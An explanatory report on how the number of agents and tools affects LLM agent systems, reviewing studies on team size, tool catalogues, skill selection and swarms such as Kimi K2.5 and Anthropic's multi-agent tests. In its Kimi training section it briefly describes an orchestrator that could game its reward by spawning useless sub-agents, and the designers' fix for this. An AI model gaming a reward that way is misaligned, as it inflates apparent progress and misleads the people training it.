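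Some models' scores changed a lot when they worked in teams. GPT-5 nano, a small model, repaired 5% of the software faults alone and 31% in the average team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 45%. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, and a model that scored unusually low or high alone by chance would probably have scored closer to its usual level on a second attempt, whether alone or in a team.

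A strong model can still gain from a team if the task is hard for it. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised the score of the newer Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%, but raised GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%. If the rule is right, a better model makes teams less useful on any given task, but users may then move to harder tasks, where teams help again.

### How well the formula predicts

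To test the regression, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success (measured by R²), or 41.3% with a measure of model ability based on the benchmarks themselves. An earlier version of the paper, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported 51.3%. The two benchmarks added since then made the tasks more varied, and several relationships that had looked strong weakened, including one involving the number of tools.

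Most of the remaining accuracy has little to do with how the agents coordinate. A formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 36.0%. Adding sixteen more parameters, many of them describing coordination, raised this by 1.3 points. The small gain is unsurprising, because the researchers gave each arrangement a single value for measures such as messages per turn and used it for every benchmark. These measures therefore add little information beyond which of the five arrangements was used.

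Choosing the best arrangement may be easier than predicting its exact score. The researchers report that the formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did less well on the three newer models, recommending a hybrid team for each when the hybrid was never the best. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored 39%, lower than a single agent. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers also claimed an R² of 0.89 on benchmarks left out of the fit, whereas in the later one they describe predicting success rates on a new kind of task as a challenge.

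### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's most quoted result is that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for orchestrated ones. This cannot mean that separate agents give 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks across the first four benchmarks, and 17 times that is more than 100%.

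Kim and colleagues calculated the 17.2 from the agents' logs as an estimate of the extra work, measured in tokens, that coordination failures cause. They also define a task-level ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. For the separate agents, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, this ratio is 1.18. The log-based measure had no significant effect on success in the regression (p = 0.658), so it is a poor predictor of how often a team will fail.

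In the logs, agents working alone left out a fact they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases. An orchestrator caught some of these omissions, reducing the rate to 8%. Coordination also introduced mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

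### From three agents to nine

Kim and colleagues estimated how the number of turns grows with the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, three agents take about 24 turns, six take 69, and ten take 157. The researchers conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four.

The formula calls for caution because it is based on the averages for five arrangements, and the arrangement mattered as much as the number of agents. Three agents took 11.4 turns when they worked separately and 26.1 when they debated. In another experiment, with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents debated, and gained little from having more than five when they had an orchestrator.

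### A conversation of one to eight agents

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu et al., 2026) examines how many agents work best in a much simpler team. Between one and eight copies of a model discussed a question for three rounds, each speaking in turn after reading everything said so far. The first agent then gave the answer. The paper tests two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It reports that as agents were added, accuracy with the larger models rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy with the smaller models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly just fell.

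The peaks are based on very little data. Each of the six main subjects had 17 questions, which the team answered three times, for 51 answers in total. In one test on abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31 correct answers (60.8%) with two agents to 37 (72.6%) with four, then fell to 33 (64.7%) with eight. A few lucky guesses could produce such a curve, especially since the three attempts repeat the same questions.

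The large declines are harder to attribute to chance. Llama-3.1-70B answered 59% of the formal logic questions correctly with one agent and 25% with eight. One agent also did better than eight in abstract algebra, computer science and philosophy. These curves aren't inverted Us, but Li and colleagues claim that shape only for systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent. That condition excludes cases where adding agents only hurts performance.

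The researchers ran two further tests to examine the cause. Larger teams produce longer conversations, and models often handle long texts badly, so the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. Accuracy still peaked at intermediate team sizes, which suggests that length alone isn't responsible, though the test used the same small samples. They also ran Llama in AutoGen, a widely used framework in which a chat manager chooses which agent speaks next. Accuracy on abstract algebra reached 75% with four and five agents and dropped to 50% with six.

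In one transcript, a team of three agents had to find every whole number x from 0 to 4 for which x^5 + 3x^3 + x^2 + 2x is divisible by 5. They correctly accepted 0 and rejected 1. One agent then tested 2 in a different formula, and none of them noticed. They never tested 3 or 4, and by the last round they were discussing the wrong formula. They answered 0 and missed 4. But the task is easy to divide, since five agents could each have tested one number in the original formula without talking to each other.

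### Partial views and shared software

Every agent in that conversation had the whole question from the start, but in the flag game from NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw only part of the flag. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents, was about the same at 32, and then declined up to 128, while token use rose with every added agent. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right country, while 64 split between two. An added agent may provide evidence for the right country, but it can also support a wrong one that fits its own part of the flag.

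The best results in the game came from GPT-4o agents that reported what they saw to a GPT-5.4 manager, and the same structure with GPT-4o as the manager did much worse. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where a stronger model helped more among the workers than as the orchestrator. A GPT-5 orchestrator with GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%, while a GPT-5 nano orchestrator with GPT-5 workers scored 21%. With Google and Anthropic models, teams with stronger workers also scored higher, by about five points. One possible explanation is that in the game, describing a patch of colour is easy and reconciling the reports is hard, while in web research the hard part is finding the fact.

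In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else. Going from 8 people to 32 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 496. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, including a shop and a library system, and found that about eight agents worked best.

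The optimum of eight agents is the team size with the fewest tokens per agent, but the total kept growing as the team did. If one agent used 10,000 tokens and eight used 4,000 each, the team would look more efficient by this measure while using more than three times as many tokens for the same application. Wu and colleagues don't report how the quality of the applications changed with the number of agents, so their curve doesn't show whether eight agents build the best application.

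A separate comparison measured quality, using a team of specialist agents that communicate mainly through a coordinator. This keeps the number of connections roughly proportional to the number of agents. On five applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework that imitates a software company, but it used four times as many tokens. Dividing the work made little difference to completion when token use was similar. The team completed 85.7% of the functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, a single coding agent that used about the same number of tokens. The team took 215 seconds on average and Claude Code took 160, though one application accounts for most of that gap.

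### Why the best size differs

The reported optima range from 4 agents to 16, partly because they come from different tasks and measures.

| Experiment | What an added agent brings | Measure | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, algebra with Qwen2.5-72B | Another opinion on the same question | Accuracy | 4 |
| Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Another worker with tools | Success | 7 |
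| Wu and colleagues, web applications | Another engineer | Tokens per agent | About 8 |
| NTT Research, flag game | A view of another part of the flag | Accuracy | 16 |

The flag game has the highest peak, as one would expect when added agents can supply evidence that the others lack. In the conversation about algebra, an added agent has no new information, so adding agents stops helping sooner.

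The overhead of adding an agent also varies. When every agent reads everything, doubling the team roughly quadruples the reading. Four agents speaking in three rounds read 66 earlier messages in total, and eight read 276. If workers report only to an orchestrator, the reading grows roughly in proportion to the team. In the simple model of coordination above, a hundredfold change in the time each agent adds moves the best team size from 3 to 30, a wider range than these experiments found. So none of their best team sizes is a safe rule for another task, or even for the same task with a different way of passing messages.

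The number of parts that agents can work on separately also limits the useful size of a team. The algebra problem has five numbers to test, so a sixth agent could only repeat another agent's work. Anthropic's search for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 covers dozens of companies, and a separate agent could look up each one.

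## What happens as the number of tools grows?

Instead of adding agents, a developer can give one agent more tools. An idle tool sends no messages, so adding one avoids most of the coordination that another agent would require. But the model has to read the tool's description and pick the right tool from the list, which gets harder as the list grows. A new tool can therefore make one task possible but slightly reduce reliability on many others.

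### Tools available, shown and used

Papers on this subject often confuse three counts: the tools available in the system's catalogue, the tools shown to the model (those whose descriptions are included in its input when it selects a tool), and the tools used on a particular task. An office assistant might have 584 tools available, show the model 20 of them, and use one to send an email.

These counts need not rise together. If a search step selects which tools the model sees, the number shown can stay at 20 while the catalogue grows from 50 to 5,000. A large catalogue may also contain many tools that nobody needs. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that solve scientific problems by writing their own tools, in the form of short programs. On the SciEvo benchmark, an older system called Creator used only 17% of its tools at least once, while the researchers'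 own system used 99%. On another set of science questions, their system used only 48%.

### How a longer list can lower success

For a task that needs one tool, the chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

success = P(a suitable tool exists) × P(the model chooses it) × P(the model uses it correctly)

The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Adding tools can raise the first probability but tends to lower the second, because the model has more wrong tools to choose from. The third depends mostly on the model and on how easy the tool is to use. In this invented example, the probability of success falls when a developer doubles the number of tools.

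| | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable tool exists | 80% | 88% |
| The model chooses it | 90% | 78% |
| The model uses it correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Success | 64.8% | 61.8% |

The extra tools make another 8% of tasks possible, and the model completes about 70% of those. But on the 80% of tasks that the first 50 tools already covered, the success rate falls from 81% to 70%, so the model completes fewer tasks overall. The drop is larger when a task needs several tools. If a task that was already possible needs three, and the model must choose and use each one correctly, the success rate falls from 53% to 35%.

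The first factor can still have a large effect. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that mostly require several tools in sequence, for example to look up a price, find an exchange rate and do a calculation. The model answered 10.8% of them correctly without tools and 69.6% with 15 tools.

### An office assistant with 584 tools

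Gillespie and Perry (2026) report in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* that Kate and colleagues (2025) found performance drops of 7% to 85% in tests with 49 to 741 tools. This range is too wide to be much use for predicting what will happen to a particular system.

Gillespie and Perry ran a more controlled test on the tool catalogue of a real productivity assistant from the software company Superhuman. The catalogue contains 584 tools in 110 packages, such as a Gmail package with more than 15 actions. They showed models part or all of the catalogue and asked them to choose tools for generated requests that do not name a tool, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline".

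The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen tools that are suitable) and recall (the share of the suitable tools that the model chooses). The last column shows the score when a search step cut the full catalogue to 20 tools before the model chose.

| Model | 120 tools shown | 325 shown | 584 shown | 20 shown from 584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.4% | 50.4% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
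| GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 48.7% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8% | 57.0% | 45.9% | 55.9% |

All three models got worse as the catalogue grew, even though they are much stronger than the small models in most studies of tool lists. Sonnet 4.5 started well ahead and lost most of its lead. When requests named the tool, however, F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size, so the difficulty is in working out which tool a vague request calls for.

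The fall in F1 suggests more harm to users than there is. As the list grew from 51 tools to 584, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 55% to 37%, but its precision fell only from 68% to 60%. The average number of suitable tools per request also doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2, because a larger catalogue includes several email programs and project trackers. A user who wants to send an email needs only one email program, so failing to select the others does no harm. With all 584 tools shown, GPT-5.4 still chose at least one suitable tool for 69% of requests.

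Some of the decline comes from real mistakes in choosing tools, since precision would not have fallen if the model had only overlooked equivalent ones. One common mistake was to choose a general-purpose assistant or search tool for a request that a specific tool could handle. The model made this mistake in 19% of its choices when it saw the full catalogue and 4% when it saw a shortlist.

Scores were lower still on 1,435 requests from real users, labelled by human annotators. GPT-5.4's F1 was 27.9% with the full catalogue and 44.4% with a shortlist. The experiment measured only the choice of tool, not how often the assistant then completed the request.

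### A formula for choosing among skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, proposes a formula for this kind of decline. A skill is a description of an ability with instructions for carrying it out, sometimes using an external tool. A developer can turn each agent in a small team into a skill and let one model do all the work. When Li did this with teams of three or four agents, a single call to GPT-4o-mini scored within four percentage points of the team or beat it, and used 54% fewer tokens. But a larger team becomes a longer list of skills for the model to choose from.

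Li's formula for the accuracy of that choice is

accuracy = α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ) − ε × I

S is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy with very few of them. κ (kappa) is the number of skills at which the first term falls to half of α, and γ determines how steeply it falls. I measures how similar the skills are to one another, and ε determines how much that similarity reduces accuracy.

Li tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on libraries of 5 to 200 artificial skills. Both models chose the correct skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills and about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted only the first term, which gave κ = 91.8 and γ = 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and κ = 83.5 and γ = 1.56 for GPT-4o.

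The first term has the same shape as the logistic curve for MacNet's agent networks, turned upside down. The fitted curve is more gradual than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical size and then drops sharply. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve loses a tenth of its starting value by about 26 skills and would not lose nine tenths until about 330, beyond the range tested. κ is also a poor limit to design for, because half the accuracy is already lost when the number of skills reaches κ.

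Duplicates may explain the decline better than a limit on how many options a model can handle. Li's pool of 200 skills consists of 40 categories with five versions of each. The table compares Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini, taking α as 0.97, with a hypothetical model that always finds the right category but picks at random among the versions in the library.

| Skills in the library | Li's fitted curve | Right category, random version |
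|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The invented model has no capacity limit, yet its accuracy falls in much the same way. It can't be exactly right, because the real models did better with small libraries, but it suggests that κ depends heavily on how many near-duplicates a library contains. If so, a value near 90 can't be used to predict κ for a library of clearly different skills.

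Another of Li's experiments supports this. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. When the 20 skills were instead ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy was 18% to 30% lower.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

A larger toolset can also lower accuracy after the system has chosen a tool. Zhang and colleagues added artificial, irrelevant tools to their original 15. Accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240 for its successor, Qwen3.5-9B.

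In this benchmark, though, the software runs every tool and puts all the results in the prompt, so the model never chooses a tool. With 120 tools, it has to find a few useful lines among more than a hundred useless ones. The decline shows how irrelevant results distract a small model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would have called the wrong tool.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of tools available and kept the number shown small. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B questions in chemistry, physics, mathematics and materials science, with libraries of 100, 250 or 500 small scientific programs. A search step retrieved the three most relevant tools, using either the whole question or each step of a plan for solving it. Averaging the results over the three models and four subjects gives these accuracies:

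| Search based on | No tools | 100 available | 250 available | 500 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 39% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Each step of the plan | 39% | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Tools improved accuracy considerably, but in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, subject and search method, accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100. One exception was GPT-3.5-turbo on physics, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.2% when the model used the whole question as its search query. With the same kind of search, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on materials science fell from 35.8% to 24.0%, below the 30.1% it scored with no tools.

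The model saw only a few tools at a time, so a longer list can't explain the decline. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger library contains more near matches, such as two versions of a gas-law calculator with different assumptions, and that these crowd the right tool out of the search results. The extra tools could also add less than usual, because the model could write a missing program itself. Many of the differences are small, and the results have no error bars. GPT-4o without tools also scored lower than the older GPT-3.5-turbo in all four subjects, which is odd. The experiment supports the claim that the benefit levels off more strongly than the claim that 500 tools are worse than 100.

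### The positive coefficient in Kim's regression

In Kim and colleagues' regression on six benchmarks, success was higher where agents had more tools (coefficient 0.166). This appears to contradict the experiments above.

But every configuration on a given benchmark had the same tools, so the 260 results contain at most six different tool counts. Benchmarks also differ in how hard their tasks are, how many steps they take and how strictly they are scored. If the benchmarks with many tools had easier tasks, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the tools. Controlling for the model's ability can't remove this problem, because the differences are between tasks.

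To isolate the effect of adding tools, an experiment has to keep the tasks the same. Gillespie and Perry tested the same 731 requests at every catalogue size, and F1 fell by 14.9 points as the catalogue grew. That comparison has the opposite bias, since the added tools were not needed for those requests and could only lower the score. A fair estimate would include both old tasks and tasks that the new tools make possible, in proportion to how often users bring them.

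### Searching the catalogue

The usual remedy is embedding search, which shows the model only the tools that match most closely. Drexler proposed this kind of vector lookup for services. Gillespie and Perry compared embedding search with several alternatives, using GPT-5.4 and all 584 tools.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, 20 tools shown | 32.8% |
| No search, all 584 shown | 42.1% |
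| A model chooses packages first, then tools | 47.9% |
| OpenAI's built-in tool search | 50.3% |
| Embedding search, 20 tools shown | 52.5% |
| All suitable tools plus random others, 20 shown | 68.8% |

Keyword search did worse than no search because many office tools have the same words in their descriptions. Anthropic also offers keyword search over tool descriptions, but this experiment did not test it. An agent that can search again with different words might do better. Choosing a package first helped less than embedding search because the model picked a correct package only 83% of the time and couldn't recover from a wrong one.

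The last row gives a rough upper limit on what better search could achieve. It is somewhat too high, because random tools are easier to reject than the similar ones a real search returns, and the suitable tools always had the same place in the list. Even this limit fell from 79.0% with a catalogue of 51 tools to 68.8% with 584, although the model saw 20 tools each time. Some of that fall again reflects the growing number of equivalent tools the model had to select for full marks.

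A developer who adds a search step also has to decide how many tools to show the model. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with 120 requests, each with one correct tool in a catalogue of 370. A keyword search ranked the tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from the top of the ranking. In the middle row, a small trained program decided how many tools Claude saw for each request.

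| Average number shown | Right tool in the list | Claude chose it when it was there | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

As the list grew, Claude chose less accurately, but the search step included the right tool more often, and this gain outweighed the loss. The five-tool list did better than the adaptive lists overall, and also on requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth. On those requests, Claude chose the right tool 60.9% of the time with five tools, but only about 48% of the time with adaptive lists, which left it out more than a third of the time. The researchers emphasise that the adaptive lists improved Claude's choices, since Claude chose the right tool 76.8% of the time on those requests when an adaptive list included it.

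Making the list even longer brings smaller gains. In the same catalogue, the right tool was among the top 50 for 90.8% of requests. If Claude chose correctly from 50 tools less than about 81% of the time, showing 50 would be worse than showing five. The researchers did not test this or whether Claude could use the tools correctly.

When the catalogue is small, a search method can score highly even if it is no better than random selection. If five of 50 tools suit a request and the system shows 30, a random selection includes at least one suitable tool more than 99% of the time. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends comparing a search method with random selection of the same number of items.

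### Pruning, describing and merging tools

A system that handles the same kinds of task repeatedly can learn which tools it needs and drop the rest. Zhang and colleagues do this by keeping the model's answer fixed, removing one tool's output from the prompt, and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes. If the probability falls a lot, the model probably relied on that tool. They average the effect over many requests of the same kind and keep the tools with the highest scores. They don't need correct answers to score the tools, but they used some to decide how many tools to keep.

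For Qwen2.5-7B, cutting the 120 tools to 43 raised accuracy from 50.8% to 59.8%, recovering just over half of the accuracy lost when the extra tools were added. A separate list for each kind of task can be much shorter. For one kind of currency question, the method cut the 120 tools to the three that the task requires. Accuracy on 40 test questions rose from 22.5% to 67.5%, and the prompt shrank from 1,830 tokens to 143.

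Pruning works badly if the system removes a tool it needs. In a harder test, where each request could draw on at most 16 of the 120 tools, the method ended with lists of four tools. These lists contained only 41% of the required tools, and accuracy was 27%. A safer option is to keep every tool available but shorten the descriptions of those that rarely help. On a benchmark of longer conversations, this raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 17.7% to 28.1%, and four other models also improved.

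More detailed tool descriptions have brought limited gains. Gillespie and Perry added examples, tags and fuller explanations to every tool, and F1 improved by less than one point. The gain was 4.2 points when the model only had to choose among the 110 packages. Li varied the instructions attached to each skill from about 30 tokens to about 300 and found no clear effect on the model's choices. Li recommends wording that distinguishes a skill from similar ones, such as "compute rolling 7-day average" instead of "process data". This fits the finding that similarity causes most errors, though Li did not test rewritten descriptions directly.

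A developer can merge tools that do the same thing. In one of Li's tests, the skills included "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one of the three counted as correct. Merging them would eliminate the errors in choosing among them without removing any ability. A model may also do better if it first chooses a group of similar skills and then one skill within it. In the same test, with 60 to 120 skills, choosing in two steps raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Because the skills within a group were nearly interchangeable, it is hard to say how much of the gain would matter to a user.

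Merging tools can also move a decision into the tool's arguments instead of removing it. If one email tool replaces separate tools for Gmail and Outlook, the model no longer has to choose between them, but it may have to specify which account to use. The model is then more likely to choose the right tool, but may be less likely to fill in the arguments correctly.

### One general tool or many specialised ones

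Even more tools can be merged into a single tool that runs code. The model can write short programs as needed to replace a calculator, a unit converter, a statistics package and a date calculator. With only one tool to choose from, it hardly ever chooses wrongly, but it has to write a correct program each time instead of calling one that has already been tested.

Suppose a code tool is suitable for 70% of tasks and the model chooses it for 99% of those. If 85% of its programs work, the model succeeds on 59% of all tasks, slightly below the 61.8% for the list of 100 tools in the earlier example. If 95% work, it succeeds on 66%. A model that writes better programs will probably also choose better from a long list, so whether the code tool does better than the list depends on which ability improves faster.

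Specialised tools did better with an older model. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. The model solved 27% of the problems by reasoning in words and 31% by writing a program for each one. It solved 45% with the researchers' system, which breaks problems into steps and builds a library of small tested programs as it goes. The system changes several things at once, so the library may account for only part of the gain.

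Newer models write much better code, and some need few specialised tools. In Strands Agents' test on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 wrote hundreds of scripts that were in effect tools it made for itself. A count of the tools that the developers supplied would leave out these scripts.

Code can't replace every tool, because many tools provide access to services as well as calculation. A program can't read a company's calendar or send an email from a user's account unless a developer has connected it to those services. The developer might replace most calculators and converters with a code tool but keep separate tools for services that need their own permissions. The system would then have fewer tools but could handle the same range of tasks or a wider one.

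## What have systems of hundreds or thousands of agents achieved?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has released swarms of up to 300 agents that work in parallel. They finish broad web searches much sooner than one agent but are only slightly more accurate on a hard search benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem. Neither company's account shows how success changed with the number of agents. Anthropic has measured this for up to 100 agents and found that the biggest gain came from the first ten.

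### An orchestrator that learns to delegate

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model can work as a single agent or as a swarm. In a swarm, one copy of the model acts as the orchestrator and creates sub-agents as the task requires. As in Anthropic's research system, each sub-agent has its own context window and sends back only its relevant findings. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* web page lists limits of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps per task.

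*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains how the orchestrator learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and ran the sub-agents on fixed earlier versions of the model, because a swarm's final score is a poor measure of each member's work. A swarm can reach the right answer despite one sub-agent's mistakes, or fail even though most of them did well. Keeping the sub-agents fixed lets the orchestrator treat their reports like the output of any other tool.

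The score has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

Without the first part of the reward, the orchestrator tends to do all the work itself. With only the first and third parts, it can earn reward by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful, so the second part rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the result.

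Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which measure how long the swarm takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 20 and 40 steps, and one more step to combine their findings. The swarm takes 72 steps, but only 42 are critical, because the slowest sub-agent determines when the orchestrator can continue. A fourth sub-agent that took 30 steps would raise the total to 102 but leave the critical steps at 42. The orchestrator therefore learns to save time even when that takes more compute.

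Accuracy and the number of agents working in parallel both rose during training. The extra agents may not have caused the improvement, because the orchestrator was also learning to divide tasks better. The method is a public example of the trained cooperation that Noam Brown argues for, although only the orchestrator learns to cooperate.

### Eighteen points or three

The best-known result for these swarms is on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information on the web. K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. Its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives its score as 83.2%, and Verdent, an AI coding company, gives the swarm's score as 86.3%. (The Decoder attributes 4,000 steps to each sub-agent, but Verdent counts them across the whole swarm, as Moonshot does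 for K2.5.)

On these figures, the swarm's advantage fell from about 18 points to 3 as the model improved and the maximum number of agents tripled. The two single-agent scores come from different set-ups, however, which weakens the evidence that better models make teams unnecessary. The 60.6% is for an agent that ran until its context window was full. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card, the newer model used a strategy called discard-all, which deletes the accumulated history when it gets too long so the agent can keep working. K2.5 also has a score with that strategy.

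| Model | One agent, no context management | One agent with discard-all | Swarm | Swarm's gain over discard-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 points |
| K2.6 | – | 83.2% | 86.3% | 3.1 points |

In the like-for-like comparison, the advantage hardly changed. Most of the original 18 points came from letting the agent work past the limit of its context window, which a single agent can also do. OpenAI's compaction had a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3. *Kimi K2.5* describes the swarm as a form of context management because it spreads a long task over many separate windows.

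The test's maximum score also affects the comparison, because K2.6 already scored 83.2% without the swarm and could gain at most 16.8 points. The swarm eliminated 18% of K2.6's failures and 14% of K2.5's, so by this measure it helped the newer model slightly more. Both percentages are based on gains of about three points, and the K2.6 swarm's score comes from a third party, so they are too uncertain to establish a trend in either direction.

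Improving the model helped more than adding the swarm. With discard-all, a single K2.6 agent scored 8.3 points higher than a single K2.5 agent and 4.8 points higher than the K2.5 swarm. K2.6 came out only twelve weeks after K2.5, according to the release dates in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

We can't tell from these scores how much a larger swarm helps, because 100 and 300 are the maximum numbers of sub-agents. If a typical question needs 20 sub-agents, raising the limit from 100 to 300 makes no difference. To measure the effect of size, Moonshot would have to run the same model on the same questions with limits of 1, 10, 30, 100 and 300 sub-agents. It could also do this with Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a harder test.

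K2.5's swarm also did better than the single agent on two other benchmarks. On WideSearch, where agents collect large sets of facts, the swarm raised F1 from 72.7% to 79.0%. But the single agent had no context management on this benchmark, and Moonshot AI counted any task that overflowed its context window as a failure. On Moonshot's own test, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%. Moonshot chose tasks for this test that divide well, including reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

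The evidence for speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the single agent took about three times as long as the swarm to reach an F1 of 30%, and about four and a half times as long to reach 70%. A higher target required more searches, which the single agent had to make in sequence, while the swarm could run most of them at the same time.

### Anthropic's curve from one agent to 100

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September 2026 model, comes closer to showing how performance changes with the number of agents. According to Understanding AI, it compares 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Going from one agent to ten improved results much more than adding agents beyond ten. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

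This is what Naam's argument predicts, at least for teams of 10 to 100 agents. However, a team that finishes sooner does not necessarily use less compute. A hundred agents working for two hours use 200 agent-hours, which would take ten agents 20 hours. If the ten match the larger team's two-hour result in less than 20 hours, they use less compute. If they need longer, the larger team uses less of both time and compute. Plotting results against total tokens would show which is the case.

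Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ, the exponent that relates progress to the number of parallel researchers, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. With those values, ten times as many agents work about 3 to 5 times as fast, which suggests that larger teams usually waste some compute. Understanding AI notes that this range is close to economists' estimates for human teams and that λ might rise as companies improve their training.

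### Work that agents can't do separately

How much a swarm gains from adding agents depends partly on whether they need one another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task that agents can do mostly without one another's work. Researchers asked 45 agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

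The swarm thus found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were in places the independent agents were not told to search. In the core code, which both searched, Anthropic judged that the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. The swarm's freedom to choose where to search may therefore explain much of the difference. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other, and the swarm was still finding new flaws at a steady rate late in the run. A swarm using the weaker Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

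Anthropic also varied the number of agents on a task where the agents depended on one another's work. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write an open-world fantasy game. An agent that wanted to change the shared program had to submit its change for merging, and changes that conflicted with another agent's were often never merged. The share of changes that agents merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models submitted 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them.

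Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by avoiding each other's files, and only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and kept merging it. This supports Brown's objection that results from older models understate what a team can do. But the share of changes merged does not measure quality, and the games were bad at every team size. They were confusing and ran at unplayable speeds. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

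Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* also argues that swarms avoid groupthink because independent agents reach different conclusions. Anthropic's observations suggest otherwise for copies of one model. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents in another swarm were free to build anything impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program.

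Separate contexts can prevent agents from combining useful facts. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options after a discussion. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one when combined. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Kimi's orchestrator does not rely on a vote, but it can still miss the decisive fact if a sub-agent leaves it out of its report.

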